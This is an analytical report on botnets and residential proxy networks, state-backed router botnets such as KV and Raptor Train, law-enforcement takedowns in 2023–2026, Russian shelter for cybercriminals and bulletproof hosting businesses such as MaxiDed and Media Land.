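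On 19 June 2026, three security companies published findings that linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices. They concluded that NetNut distributed the software that turned these devices into exit nodes, with little or no consent from their owners. Alarum disputed that NetNut was a botnet. Google later found NetNut components made for BadBox 2.0 as well, so one device could be earning money for several businesses.

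On 2 July the FBI and IRS investigators seized hundreds of NetNut's domains. Google disabled accounts that NetNut had used to control its devices and set Play Protect, Android's built-in security service, to disable apps containing NetNut's kits. Google Threat Intelligence Group believed these measures had reduced the number of devices available to NetNut by millions. However, Play Protect runs only on certified devices, and the boxes in the Popa botnet typically used unofficial versions of Android. The seizures could cut those boxes' connection to NetNut but left the software on them.

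### XCPE and the manufacturer's back door

Buying a certified device was sensible advice, but XCPE, the botnet of 1.3 million television boxes introduced earlier, included certified models. According to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026), the manufacturer, Videostrong, passed Google's certification tests by having the malicious code load only after the owner first switched the box on. Google has since changed its review process.

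The malware had full control of the box and could install apps without the owner's permission, record the screen and switch off Play Protect's checks. If an owner deleted it, it came back at the next restart, because the box kept a spare copy in a protected part of its storage. *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026) noted that by 8 November, about a week after the announcement, Google had published no instructions for removing the malware from boxes already sold.

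The infection is therefore likely to last about as long as the boxes do, much as Conficker lasted on old computers. The operation of late October 2026 targeted control of the boxes instead of the infection. Google took legal action to remove the domains and servers that Videostrong used to send orders to the boxes. It also acted against the domains of Videostrong's affiliates, the businesses that paid to have their own software on the boxes.

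The second measure may have mattered more. The affiliates had other ways of reaching devices, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) estimates that taking their domains would cut off at least 10 million devices besides Videostrong's. Brundage thought the number of affected devices was probably much higher than 1.3 million, and that the operation was probably the largest yet against television boxes with back doors.

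### Whether the capacity disappeared or moved

The best evidence on this comes from IPIDEA. Before the action against it in January 2026, Lumen's researchers saw an average of about 8.5 million of its proxies a day. The action cut that number by about 40 per cent and left about 5 million devices still connecting, according to uinat.pages.dev, an anonymous site whose figures need better confirmation. If they are roughly right, IPIDEA was still larger than most of its competitors.

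IPIDEA then began reselling other companies' capacity, while rivals pursued its customers. Shifter, another proxy seller, told stranded buyers in an advertisement that they needed a working provider more than a slightly cheaper one. Together with NetNut's growth, this is good evidence that much of the demand moved to other suppliers, but it does not show how many of the devices did.

In *Why 79 Million Proxy IPs Don't Disappear After a Takedown*, IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, reports finding nearly 79 million proxy addresses across six providers in 90 days. Of these, 46 per cent were in more than one provider's pool, and the overlap between providers was 74 to 88 per cent. These higher figures presumably describe pairs of providers that share unusually many addresses.

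Because the brands' pools overlap, the market has fewer devices than the brands advertise in total, and closing one brand removes only the devices that no other brand can sell. If two brands each have 5 million devices and 4 million of those are in both pools, they advertise 10 million between them but have only 6 million. Closing one would remove just 1 million from the market. At the overlaps IPinfo measured, closing a brand would remove only 12 to 26 per cent of its addresses from the market, provided the other brands could still reach the rest.

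That condition depends on why the pools overlap. If a television box runs software from several independent sellers, its connection stays on the market when one of them closes. But if several brands only resell one seller's pool, they all lose it together. Shifter's advertisement lists ten brands that drew on IPIDEA and says that buyers of several different products lost service at once. So a high overlap can make the trade harder or easier to disrupt, and IPinfo's percentages alone do not show which effect is larger.

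IPinfo's total also counts addresses rather than devices. Böck and colleagues measured about five addresses per device over 28 days. At that ratio, 79 million addresses would mean fewer than 16 million devices, and the ratio could well be higher over 90 days. Two unrelated devices in the same home can also make one address appear in two pools. These errors affect IPinfo's total more than its general conclusion, which agrees with what Google saw.

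IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground*, which draws on data from more than 110 proxy networks before, during and after the IPIDEA action, concluded that the infrastructure stayed in place. IPinfo sells residential proxy detection, so it has a commercial interest in the problem persisting. But Google, which had less reason to play down the success of its own operation, also warned that lasting disruption would require action against several connected providers.

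The NetNut and XCPE operations came closer to that. NetNut was one of the main services IPIDEA's customers turned to, and XCPE supplied devices to several proxy businesses, including NetNut. Even if each action only moved capacity to another supplier, the police and Google were at least closing some of the suppliers it could move to. It is too early to say how far total supply has fallen since November.

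### Shelter in a legal grey zone

Many proxy sellers are protected in a different way from criminals in a haven, because their business can be legal. Renting out a household's connection is generally lawful if the household has agreed, and so is paying to use one to compare prices or test a website. To treat a seller as a criminal, the authorities have to show that the household hadn't agreed or that the seller knew the connection was being abused.

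That is difficult because many companies may be involved in supplying a single connection. A manufacturer preloads an app, the app contains a software kit, the kit's owner sells capacity to a proxy brand, and the brand sells it to a reseller, who deals with the customer. Each company can say that it relied on the one before it to get consent. One large provider told Krebs on Security (2025) that all the households in its network had opted in and that others had wrongly attributed addresses to its network.

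Even careful sellers may have hijacked devices in their supply. The same article reported that two big providers, Luminati and Oxylabs, checked customers, including by video call, and strictly forbade resale, unlike most of their competitors. A year later, Google named AppSalt, also known as Honeygain and owned by Oxylabs, among the providers whose kits XCPE's boxes routinely downloaded. This does not show that Oxylabs knew how its software got there, but it does show that checking customers is no substitute for checking the households that supply the connections.

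Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* gives a rough idea of how often residential proxies overlap with malware infections. Between 19 January and 15 March 2026, the company saw 53 million exit nodes, and about 20 per cent of them also contacted its botnet sinkholes. Some of that traffic may have come from a different infected device in the same home, but Bitsight could only see botnets whose traffic reached its sinkholes, and many people who never agreed to be exit nodes have no other malware. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of households that consented, but it is hard to reconcile with a trade made up mainly of willing participants.

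Legal uncertainty gives sellers advantages they would not have in a lawless territory. They can advertise openly, sign up large companies as customers and raise money from investors. In October 2026 Oxylabs relaunched as Source with $130 million from the private equity firm Warburg Pincus, at a reported valuation of $3.6 billion. Alarum was one of the best-performing shares on the Tel Aviv exchange in 2024. Such companies can also afford lawyers. Before the security companies published their findings about Popa, Alarum said it reserved the right to sue anyone whose reports might damage its brand.

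The lawful business also slows the authorities down. Globes, citing Bloomberg, reported that FBI agents had been examining possible links between NetNut and Popa for more than a year. There is little political pressure to close the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy group, held a discussion just after the IPIDEA action and reported in *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) that the subject was still unfamiliar to many people in Washington.

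But a listed company has a share price and investors who can sue it, so it has much more to lose once the authorities do act than a criminal group sheltered by a friendly government. Alarum's shares fell by more than 70 per cent within days of the seizure, leaving them 96 per cent below their peak. The company suspended traffic through the affected services for several days to investigate, promised to cooperate and said that no authority had formally contacted it. In August the Rosen Law Firm's *ALAR Investors Have Opportunity to Lead Alarum Technologies Ltd. Securities Fraud Lawsuit* (2026) announced a class action on behalf of people who had bought the shares.

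Private companies can also impose penalties that would mean little to an outlaw. Google banned Videostrong, and any future subsidiaries, from making certified Android devices or supplying software to other certified manufacturers. American courts have little power over Videostrong because it is in China, but it needed Google's approval to sell its boxes as certified products.

The grey zone therefore protects the trade better than it protects any one seller. NetNut's domains could disappear in a day, but its customers could look for another supplier that same day without dealing with obvious criminals. As long as renting out household connections is legal and checks on their origin are weak, connections from hijacked devices can be sold alongside those of people who agreed to share theirs.

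## State-run botnets of routers and other edge devices

Intelligence services rent residential proxies from the same sellers as criminals, but several also use botnets that they or their contractors control. In April 2026, security agencies from ten countries warned that most Chinese state-backed hacking groups now use such networks, according to TechRadar. The bots are mainly edge devices, which sit where a private network meets the internet. They include routers and firewalls, as well as cameras and storage drives exposed to the internet.

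### Why spies use other people's routers

Routers run day and night, security software rarely covers them, and their owners have little reason to check them while the connection works. Many also stay in use after their "end of life", when the manufacturer stops issuing security patches. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, from December 2023, says hackers probably chose the routers in one Chinese botnet for this reason.

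As with a residential proxy, the router's location makes the traffic look local. A hacker in China can attack a water company in Texas through a Texan router, and blocking foreign addresses won't stop the attack.

A botnet for this purpose can be very small. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* reports that the main part of that botnet averaged just over 100 exploited devices a month. A spy group with a short list of targets needs only a few routers near each one, while a business like 911 S5 needed addresses wherever its customers might want to appear.

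### The KV botnet and Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state-backed group that has targeted American communications, energy, transport and water companies. U.S. officials believe it was preparing to disrupt these services in a conflict. It hid its hacking by using the KV botnet, which included hundreds of small-office routers in the United States, nearly all of them Cisco and NetGear models past their end of life. In *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, the Justice Department blames Chinese state-sponsored hackers for the infections. Black Lotus Labs found that several Chinese groups used the network, so Volt Typhoon may not have built it alone.

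On 6 December 2023 a judge in Texas gave the FBI 14 days to act on infected routers anywhere in the country, under the same rule as in the Emotet and Qakbot cases. The FBI planned to use the botnet's own commands, first sending one that only infected routers would answer, to find out which other machines they communicated with. It would then order the routers to delete the malware and change their settings to block contact with the rest of the botnet. Unlike in the Emotet and Qakbot operations, the FBI did not ask to install any software. It also left any other malware on the routers in place.

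The operators seem to have noticed almost immediately. On 8 December, Black Lotus Labs saw them spend eight straight hours trying to reinfect devices, and nearly ten hours the next day. Over four days they contacted 3,045 devices. Of these, 2,158 were NetGear ProSAFE firewalls, about a third of all such firewalls online worldwide. About a fifth of the 3,045 contacted the operators' server on more than one day, which Black Lotus Labs took as a sign of reinfection.

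The operators had also started using backup servers around 5 December, the day before the judge signed the warrant. Lumen, the lab's parent company, stopped carrying traffic to the botnet's servers as its researchers found them, and cut off the backups in early January. The researchers saw no replacements that month and judged the main part of the botnet inert. The operators could still find thousands of vulnerable firewalls but needed working servers to control them.

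### The part of the botnet that recovered

Another part of the KV botnet, called JDY, searched the internet for possible targets. The FBI does not seem to have focused on it, but it shrank from about 1,500 bots to 650 by mid-January 2024. Black Lotus Labs thought the operators had neglected it while trying to save the main part.

In November 2024, SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet* reported that the security company SecurityScorecard had seen the botnet return that September on NetGear, Cisco and MikroTik devices. SecurityScorecard called the new cluster JDYFJ, so it may have been a revival of JDY, but it relayed traffic, as the main part of the original botnet had.

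By June 2026 JDY was back to more than 1,500 devices, most in the United States. It had once consisted of only two Cisco router models, but Black Lotus Labs now found devices from at least seven manufacturers, including Ubiquiti, Hikvision and Linksys. Most of the addresses JDY scanned belonged to the U.S. military and associated organisations. When a new flaw in Fortinet security equipment became public, JDY immediately began scanning for more of that equipment, apparently to find targets before their owners could install the patch.

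The operation therefore did lasting damage to the relay network but only temporary damage to the scanning network. Volt Typhoon remained active, and in August 2024 researchers found it exploiting a previously unknown flaw in software used by internet providers.

### The GRU's router networks

Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, has repeatedly lost router networks and found new ones. In 2022 the US Justice Department disrupted Cyclops Blink, a GRU botnet of thousands of devices, by removing the malware from the devices that controlled the others. The owners still had to fix the flaw that let the GRU in.

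The GRU took over its next known botnet from criminals. The criminals had installed malware called Moobot on Ubiquiti routers whose owners had never changed the default administrator password. The GRU's Unit 26165, also known as Fancy Bear or APT28, then used Moobot to add its own files and turn the botnet into an espionage tool. Among other things, the unit used the routers in phishing campaigns against governments, armed forces and companies.

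The FBI acted against this botnet in January 2024, and the Justice Department announced the operation in February. The department said the network had hundreds of routers, while an FBI official said it had more than a thousand in the United States and abroad. The court let the FBI copy and delete stolen data and malicious files, and change the routers' firewall rules to block remote management. During the operation, the FBI could also collect routing information that would reveal any GRU attempt to interfere, but not the content of anyone's communications.

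The same unit also broke into thousands of TP-Link routers worldwide, starting by the end of 2024 at the latest. It changed their settings so that devices using the routers looked up internet addresses on GRU servers. For selected targets, those servers gave the address of a fake version of a real service, such as Microsoft's webmail, and the GRU collected passwords and emails. This stretches the definition of a botnet, because the GRU mainly needed the altered settings and the routers' owners were among its possible targets.

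In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had reset these settings on routers in more than 23 states and blocked the GRU's original way in. The operation covered only the part of the network in the United States. Three months later the FBI and its partners warned that a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, was also exploiting vulnerable routers around the world, according to CircleID's *FBI Warns of Russian Cyber Campaign Targeting Vulnerable Routers*.

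### Raptor Train and the company that ran it

Raptor Train was much larger than the KV botnet or the GRU's Moobot network. It contained home and office routers, cameras, video recorders and storage drives. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* says that Integrity Technology Group, a publicly traded company in Beijing, developed and controlled the botnet. Customers could log in to an application carrying one of the company's main brands, select infected devices and choose from a menu of attacks. The FBI believes the company was also responsible for the break-ins that security companies attribute to Flax Typhoon, a group known for targeting Taiwan.

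Published estimates of the botnet's size differ widely. The Justice Department put it at more than 200,000 devices, and a joint U.S. advisory put it at over 260,000 in June 2024, according to SC Media's *Chinese hackers build massive IoT botnet, feds warn*. Black Lotus Labs, which discovered the botnet in 2023, counted about 60,000 active devices at its peak in June of that year and an average of about 30,000 in August 2024. The larger figures probably include many devices that were no longer infected.

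Raptor Train had three tiers. The infected devices reported to rented servers around the world, which the operators managed from other servers, mostly in Hong Kong or mainland China. The number of rented servers grew from no more than five in 2022 to about 60 by the summer of 2024. The operators also managed them by hand, almost exclusively on weekdays during Chinese working hours.

In September 2024 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had taken control of the operators' infrastructure and used it to send commands that disabled the malware on the infected devices. During the operation, someone tried to stop the FBI by flooding its servers with traffic, but the attack failed. Black Lotus Labs had found that Raptor Train could launch such attacks but had never seen it do so, and suspected that its operators were saving the ability for later.

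### QTFY and the seizures of August 2026

The latest U.S. operation was against QTFY, a group employed by the Chinese company Nanjing Xinjiuwei. FBI, NSA and CNMF's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a contractor with former soldiers on its staff and business links to units of China's Ministry of State Security. Its scanning system, QScan, found vulnerable devices and had more than 200 ways to break into systems. On one day in 2024, it processed over two million scanning and break-in tasks. Hijacked devices then joined QTRouter, a network for hiding where attacks came from.

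QTRouter also used rented servers and commercial proxy services, so QTFY did not depend entirely on devices it had hijacked. Users could send traffic through several of these in turn, which made it harder to trace and mixed it with the traffic of ordinary proxy customers.

The Justice Department (2026) listed NASA, the Federal Reserve and the U.S. Senate among the victims, though according to the joint advisory, QTFY scanned the Senate's systems in March 2026 and failed to gain access. In its May 2024 campaign, the group took data from over 300 organisations, including defence contractors, banks and universities.

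On 26 August 2026 the department announced that it had seized domains used by both platforms. *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that QTFY had exploited devices in more than 130 countries. Both platforms stopped working because their software contained the seized domain names and needed them for communication and login. QTFY had not given them a fallback like that of the much older Conficker malware.

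As with earlier domain seizures, the hijacked devices still needed cleaning and patching. The company could also release new versions of its software with different domain names. It had already moved QScan to new domain names in December 2025, and many of the system's servers changed addresses about once a month.

### Why cleaned routers get infected again

Restarting a router was enough to remove the KV malware, but few owners did so, because they did not know their router was infected. A restart also undid the FBI's protective changes, so an owner who followed the usual advice and restarted a cleaned router would make it vulnerable to the same attack again. Manufacturers were never going to fix the flaw in most of these models, so the FBI urged owners to replace them.

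The FBI told owners of the Moobot routers to do a factory reset, which clears out malicious files but also removes the FBI's firewall rules and restores the default password. The router is then open to the same attack unless the owner chooses a new password. Resetting the router and changing the password is free, whereas the owner of an unsupported router has to buy a new one.

The FBI made its changes reversible partly because the routers belonged to innocent people, who might have had their own reasons for wanting remote access. Because the changes can be undone, lasting protection depends on the owners. The FBI asked internet providers to notify many of them, but such warnings often achieve nothing, as happened with Conficker.

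Raptor Train's operators had little need to keep individual devices. Most of their malware could not survive a restart, and a device stayed in the botnet for only 17 days on average. To maintain 30,000 devices, they would have needed roughly 1,800 infections a day, many of them probably reinfections. In the earlier model, with this loss of about 6 per cent a day, the botnet would have regained half its size in about 12 days if the FBI had cleaned every device but left recruitment running. Taking over the servers was therefore at least as important as disabling the malware.

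### What state backing adds

State backing gives a botnet's operators time and money. QTFY built a database from nearly a decade of scanning, so when a new flaw appeared it could quickly look up who was vulnerable. Raptor Train's operators used previously unknown flaws, which are expensive to find or buy, and spent four years expanding the network. A government can also pay to keep a botnet idle until a crisis, whereas a criminal gang normally has to make money from its bots.

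The more important advantage is probably protection from arrest. YunHe Wang, the alleged operator of 911 S5, was living abroad when police in Singapore arrested him. Integrity Technology Group could sell access to hijacked devices under its own brand from an office in Beijing. The Justice Department reported no arrests when it announced the three operations in 2024, so the people who built and used the botnets were free to start again.

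But state backing did little to protect the botnets. Their devices and many of their servers were in countries where the sponsoring government had no authority, and private researchers could see the traffic between them. The FBI could use the KV, Moobot and Raptor Train malware to send its own commands to the bots. This suggests that these botnets had weaker protection against forged commands than the best criminal ones, such as GameOver Zeus, which was checking signatures on its commands a decade earlier.

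Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, expects China to keep building such networks because they are so useful, but still thinks disrupting them is worthwhile. The results so far support both views. The main part of the KV botnet was still largely defunct two and a half years after the FBI acted, but JDY had recovered and the GRU had moved on to another make of router. Each operation deprived the sponsors of equipment and forced them to redo work, but did not reach their staff or the management servers in China, which a haven protected all along.

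## The territory that botnets still need

A botnet still depends on territory, even though its bots work in any country whether or not the government there approves. Its operator has to live somewhere, and most operators keep their command servers in rented racks. What happened to a botnet and the person running it has often depended on what the authorities in those places were willing to do.

### Operators who stayed at home and operators who travelled

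Evgeniy Bogachev, the Russian whom American prosecutors charged with running the GameOver Zeus botnet, lost control of it in 2014 but remained free. The US Justice Department's *Reward Announced for Cyber Fugitive* offered up to $3 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction and said he was believed to be in Russia. IBTimes UK's *World's most wanted hacker Evgeniy Bogachev fuelled Kremlin's espionage efforts* relayed reports that he was living there openly and owned luxury cars and a yacht.

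The FBI had tried to arrest Bogachev earlier. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine’s failed cybercrime investigation* (2021) describes a joint operation that planned raids in Russia, Ukraine, Britain and the United States for 29 September 2010, with him as the top target. The operation failed to stop him. GameOver Zeus, the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, appeared a year later, so most or all of the losses the FBI blames on it came after the operation.

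Maksim Yakubets, who once worked with Bogachev, founded Evil Corp, a Moscow gang that extorted about $300 million from victims around the world. *Evil Corp* (2024), a report by Britain's National Crime Agency, describes the gang as a family business whose members worked out of Moscow cafés and went on holiday together. The United States has offered $5 million for Yakubets's arrest. Rustam Gallyamov, the alleged leader of Qakbot, was also thought to be in Russia when prosecutors charged him.

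Peter Levashov, the Russian who created the Kelihos botnet, was caught after he travelled to Spain. An American court issued a warrant for him on 24 March 2017, and Spanish police arrested him in Barcelona two weeks later. Kelihos included at least 50,000 infected computers at the time, according to the US Justice Department. Within three days of the arrest, the department announced action to dismantle the botnet. Spain extradited Levashov in February 2018.

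YunHe Wang, the alleged operator of 911 S5, was also living abroad. The judgment in his Singapore case shows how different an ordinary country is from a haven. Lum reports that the judges said the Singaporean authorities' main job was to help with the American request, not to investigate the alleged crimes. The police could rely on what the Americans told them about his belongings unless it was clearly wrong. Even so, Wang was still in Singapore fighting extradition more than two years after his arrest.

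Russian criminals know that travelling abroad is dangerous. Mikhail Matveev, a ransomware suspect wanted by the United States, once advised other criminals to "travel local, and don't go abroad", according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024). A New York lawyer who has defended many accused Russian hackers told the Miami Herald that the well-known ones no longer travel.

They may have to stay at home for many years. In 2012 American prosecutors indicted a developer for Jabber Zeus, an earlier gang that also included Yakubets. KrebsOnSecurity identified the developer as Yuriy Rybtsov, from the Ukrainian city of Donetsk, which Russia now controls. He was arrested in Italy and was in American custody by November 2025, thirteen years after the indictment.

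### How often the police catch them

Famous cases are a poor guide to how well a haven works in general. Flare's *Arrest and Sentencing Disparities Across Russian-Speaking Threat Actors* counts arrests from 2000 to 2026. Police caught 83 (31 per cent) of the 266 Russians whom Western governments had indicted or sanctioned, and 34 (69 per cent) of the 49 indicted Ukrainians. Other former Soviet countries had few suspects, but most had even higher arrest rates. Police caught all 15 Estonians and 7 of the 8 suspects from Kazakhstan.

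These figures probably exaggerate the difference a haven makes. The Russian total includes people under sanctions, and governments often impose sanctions because they have little hope of making an arrest. Prosecutors also tend to keep an indictment secret while they think they can still catch the suspect. Nobody can count the criminals whom investigators never identified. But these biases are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because prosecutors choose when to publish indictments of Ukrainians too.

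Police caught 83 Russians, mostly because the suspects travelled. Of the arrests of suspects from the former Soviet Union, 79 per cent took place outside the suspect's own country. The arrests have accumulated slowly. Firstpost (2017) reported that the United States obtained the extradition of only about two Russian cybercriminals a year between 2010 and the start of 2017.

Outcomes after an arrest vary a lot. American prosecutors wanted Levashov to serve 12 to 14.5 years, but the judge gave him 33 months, which he had already served in Spain and the United States, according to The Record's *Kelihos botnet creator sentenced to time served*. Some suspects have gone home early in prisoner exchanges between Russia and the West, so a government can sometimes protect its criminals even after another country has caught them.

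### How shelter in Russia works

Russia has no extradition treaty with the United States, and its constitution forbids handing over its own citizens. These laws keep Russian hackers at home out of reach of foreign police, but Russian police could still arrest them under Russian law. They have mostly chosen not to when the victims are abroad. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the golden rule of Russian cybercrime is that those who never hack or steal from Russians have little to fear.

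Ransomware gangs that rent out their software have long banned their customers from attacking Russia and its former Soviet allies. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a report by Recorded Future, a security company that monitors criminal forums, found that since May 2024 the gangs had also been blocking attacks on the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. The gangs seem to be avoiding countries that the Russian government would not want to offend.

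Some gangs also work for the state. According to *Evil Corp*, Russian intelligence services before 2019 tasked Evil Corp with attacking and spying on NATO countries. The gang's main protector was Eduard Benderskiy, Yakubets's father-in-law and a former senior FSB officer. After the United States sanctioned the gang in December 2019, Benderskiy arranged security for its senior members and used his influence to keep the Russian authorities away from them.

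The evidence about the Conti ransomware gang is weaker because it comes largely from leaked chats in which members may have been boasting. One member, known as Professor, gave a list to the GRU and mentioned contacts in Russia's foreign intelligence service who wanted information about COVID-19. Recorded Future thinks it most likely that Russian cybercriminals pay security services for protection and that the services ask for data or attacks in return.

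### Where the shelter fails

Russia does sometimes arrest cybercriminals. In September 2024 American and European authorities seized the servers and money of Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and two related money-laundering services. About a week later Russia's Investigative Committee announced that it had arrested nearly 100 people connected with Cryptex and one of the other services, and seized roubles worth $16 million. Sergey Ivanov, who ran the services, was still in custody that December.

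Recorded Future argues that an investigation of this size can't have started only a week earlier, so the Russian authorities had probably been watching Cryptex for some time and acted when foreign pressure made it embarrassing. Money launderers were also easy to give up because they supplied little intelligence. This is plausible, but rivalry between agencies could explain much of it too. Conti members believed that the intelligence services sympathised with them while the ordinary police did not, and it was the Investigative Committee that moved against Cryptex.

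Other arrests fit the golden rule. In April 2025 police arrested the head of Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company. Western governments accused Aeza of serving ransomware gangs, but the Russian case concerned a drug market with mainly Russian customers. Police also arrested people connected with Mamont, malware used to steal from the bank accounts of Russian phone users.

Members of the most valuable gangs have faced less risk of punishment. Russian media reported the arrest of a TrickBot member in July 2024, two months after Germany put him on its wanted list, and police detained a Conti member that September. Germany later named four more TrickBot members, including the alleged leader, Vitalii Kovalev. By October 2025 Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of those four. In June 2025 a Russian court convicted four members of the REvil ransomware gang of trafficking in payment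 card data and sentenced them to time served.

A gang that has bought an official's protection can also lose it if he leaves his job or is arrested. In January 2025 the Russian government seized $10 million in bitcoin from a former Investigative Committee officer in a bribery case involving the leaders of a criminal forum.

A haven can't undo everything foreign governments do. Russian authorities weren't pursuing Evil Corp, but the gang still had to hide from its customers and victims after the 2019 sanctions. The National Crime Agency says the sanctions forced it to stop using Dridex, its main malware, and to keep changing the name of its ransomware. Members abandoned online accounts and restricted their movements, and the gang's influence declined. The agency helped prepare the sanctions, so it has some reason to view them favorably. One victim still paid the gang $40 million in 2020 or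 2021, the largest known ransom at the time.

### Hosting companies that ignore complaints

The servers that control a botnet also need shelter, because a hosting company will normally disconnect a server when it receives a well-founded complaint. A bulletproof host lets criminals keep using its servers and often helps them do so. Trend Micro calls the hosting of command servers a "holy grail" for many cybercriminals, because those who lose these servers can lose control of all their infected machines.

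The early bulletproof hosts of the 2000s ran their own networks. This gave them control but made them easy to find, because so much spam and malware came from one block of internet addresses. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) notes that such hosts also have to keep changing the companies that connect them to the internet, as one after another ends its contract.

The CyberBunker was a physical haven in a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, in western Germany. Its owner bought the bunker in 2013 and filled it with servers for customers that included drug markets. About 600 police officers raided it in September 2019. The thick walls had kept out intruders but not German police with a warrant, who found all the servers in one place. In December 2021 a court in Trier sentenced the owner to five years and nine months in prison. It convicted him and seven others of belonging to a criminal organisation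 but acquitted them of assisting in their customers' individual crimes.

Most hosting providers that serve criminals now rent servers from ordinary hosting companies and sublet them, instead of trying to defend a building. This mixes the criminals' traffic with that of lawful customers.

### Inside MaxiDed

*Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) draws on unusually good evidence about such a business. Dutch and Thai police closed the bulletproof host MaxiDed in May 2018 and seized its records for the previous seven years. The researchers checked these records against more than two years of wiretaps, payment records and archived copies of MaxiDed's website.

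MaxiDed had registered as a company in Dominica, in the Caribbean, but it had no network of its own. It was a marketplace, and a typical sale went like this:

1. A merchant found a server for rent at a lawful hosting company and listed it on MaxiDed at a higher price, ticking boxes for the kinds of abuse that he would allow.
2. A customer chose the server and paid MaxiDed in advance, without knowing that the merchant existed.
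3. The merchant rented the server from the hosting company, which in most cases had no idea what it was for.
4. MaxiDed kept 20 per cent of the price.

If the hosting company shut the server down early, the customer lost the money. MaxiDed sometimes helped for an extra fee. In one exchange, a customer whose server had stopped working admitted to running a command server on it and asked for a fresh installation. The administrator said it would be ready in a few minutes.

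The servers came from 394 hosting companies. Fifteen of those companies supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold, but merchants could easily have switched to others. Moldova had the most of these servers, followed by Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the Netherlands. Several of those countries have active cybercrime police. MaxiDed's customers relied much less on friendly governments than on replacing servers faster than anyone could get them removed.

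They didn't need to replace servers very often. Hosting companies cut off at most 23 per cent of the servers in any category before the lease ended. The riskiest category, which allowed customers to send traffic with forged addresses, lost 19 per cent early, but that understates the risk because those servers were typically rented for only 31 days. Servers whose sellers didn't permit abuse were typically leased for 91 days, and 16 per cent were cut off early, or about 6 per cent a month. The riskiest servers were therefore roughly three times as likely to be cut off in a given month, though about four in five still lasted the whole lease.

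This protection was cheap. A typical physical server cost $146 a month with permission for abuse and $95 without it. Merchants listed 14,931 abuse-tolerant packages over the seven years and sold only 3,066 of them even once, so supply far exceeded demand. MaxiDed made only about $280,000 in profit, before paying its staff. Its owners earned much more from a file-sharing site they ran on servers from their own marketplace.

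Noroozian and colleagues concluded that "bulletproof" was the wrong word for a business that left its customers to deal with shutdowns. They saw few weak points in the supply of servers, apart from two merchants who offered 89 per cent of the abuse-tolerant packages. Outsiders could hardly have identified those merchants before the seizure, and afterwards the merchants could move to another marketplace. The weak point was MaxiDed itself, which had one website, one database and two people whom the police could arrest.

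### The sanctions of 2025

The people behind Russian hosting companies are harder to arrest, so Western governments have used sanctions against them. Sanctions freeze any assets these governments can reach and forbid their citizens and companies to do business with the target. That can hurt a hosting company, which needs other companies to supply its servers and internet connections.

In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Siberian company that had rented servers to users of the LockBit ransomware. Dutch police took 127 of its servers in Amsterdam offline at about the same time. Zservers' staff were safe in Russia, but much of the equipment they rented out was within reach of foreign police.

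The United States sanctioned Aeza in July. Aeza responded by changing names and moving its infrastructure to front companies such as Hypercore, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*. The Record reported that the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore on 19 November, about four months after the first sanctions.

The main target that day was Media Land. Ransomware gangs including LockBit and Play had used its servers. The sanctions also covered three of its leaders and three related businesses, according to the Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025). The National Crime Agency (2025) said companies like Media Land provided a digital "safe haven" that could appear resistant to takedowns.

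By the time of the sanctions, Media Land's general director, Aleksandr Volosovik, had been hosting criminals for some sixteen years, the last six of them after a journalist had exposed him. In July 2019 KrebsOnSecurity's *Meet the World’s Biggest ‘Bulletproof’ Hoster* (2019) reported that a man known as Yalishanda had run one of the most popular bulletproof services for at least ten years, and set out clues to his real identity. The Australian Federal Police (2025) gave Yalishanda as Volosovik's alias.

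American prosecutors later indicted Volosovik, two colleagues and two companies. The US Justice Department said the defendants worked from an "overseas haven" and had victims in Ohio and 20 other states. The government also offered up to $10 million for information about their associates with links to a foreign government, which suggests it suspects the Russian state of using or protecting the business.

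Renaming a company protects it less when its equipment or staff are in a country that will act against it. *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough*, a blog post by the domain name company NameOcean, reports that Dutch financial investigators raided the rebranded successor of another host, Stark Industries, on 22 May 2026.

### A fixed haven and a botnet side by side

A fixed haven here means equipment in a building or country whose authorities leave it alone. The rented servers of a business like MaxiDed fall between a haven and a botnet.

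| | Fixed haven | Botnet |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in one place | As much as the owner can buy, power and cool | One device, or a few, in each home or office |
| Network speed | Fast connections, and very short delays between machines in the same building | Limited by home upload speeds, with longer delays between homes |
| Time to detection | Often short, but detection may change nothing | From days to years, and detection usually leads to losses |
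| Time to rebuild | Minutes to days for a rented server, months for a company, perhaps never for a building | Weeks to about a year |
| Exposure to a single decision | High | Low for the bots, high for servers and domain names |
| Dependence on protectors | High | None for the bots, but often high for the operator |

The haven is clearly better for computing. A rented server can commonly send a gigabit per second, as much as about 2,300 of the home connections in the Torpig botnet. Home connections have improved since 2009, but matching one server would still take 50 of them at 20 megabits per second each. An operator can also use far fewer devices at once than a botnet's reported total. SC Media's *FBI takes down 911 S5 botnet* reports that at least 200,000 of the 19 million addresses, or about 1 per cent, were available to customers at any one time.

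A botnet depends much more on staying hidden than a bulletproof host does, because its operator can lose an infected machine the same day the machine's owner or internet provider notices the infection. 911 S5 operated for about six years before the American investigation began in December 2020, and police then bought 60 of its connections to see how it worked. A bulletproof host has to advertise, so investigators can find it easily, but Volosovik, who ran one, stayed in business for years after he was exposed.

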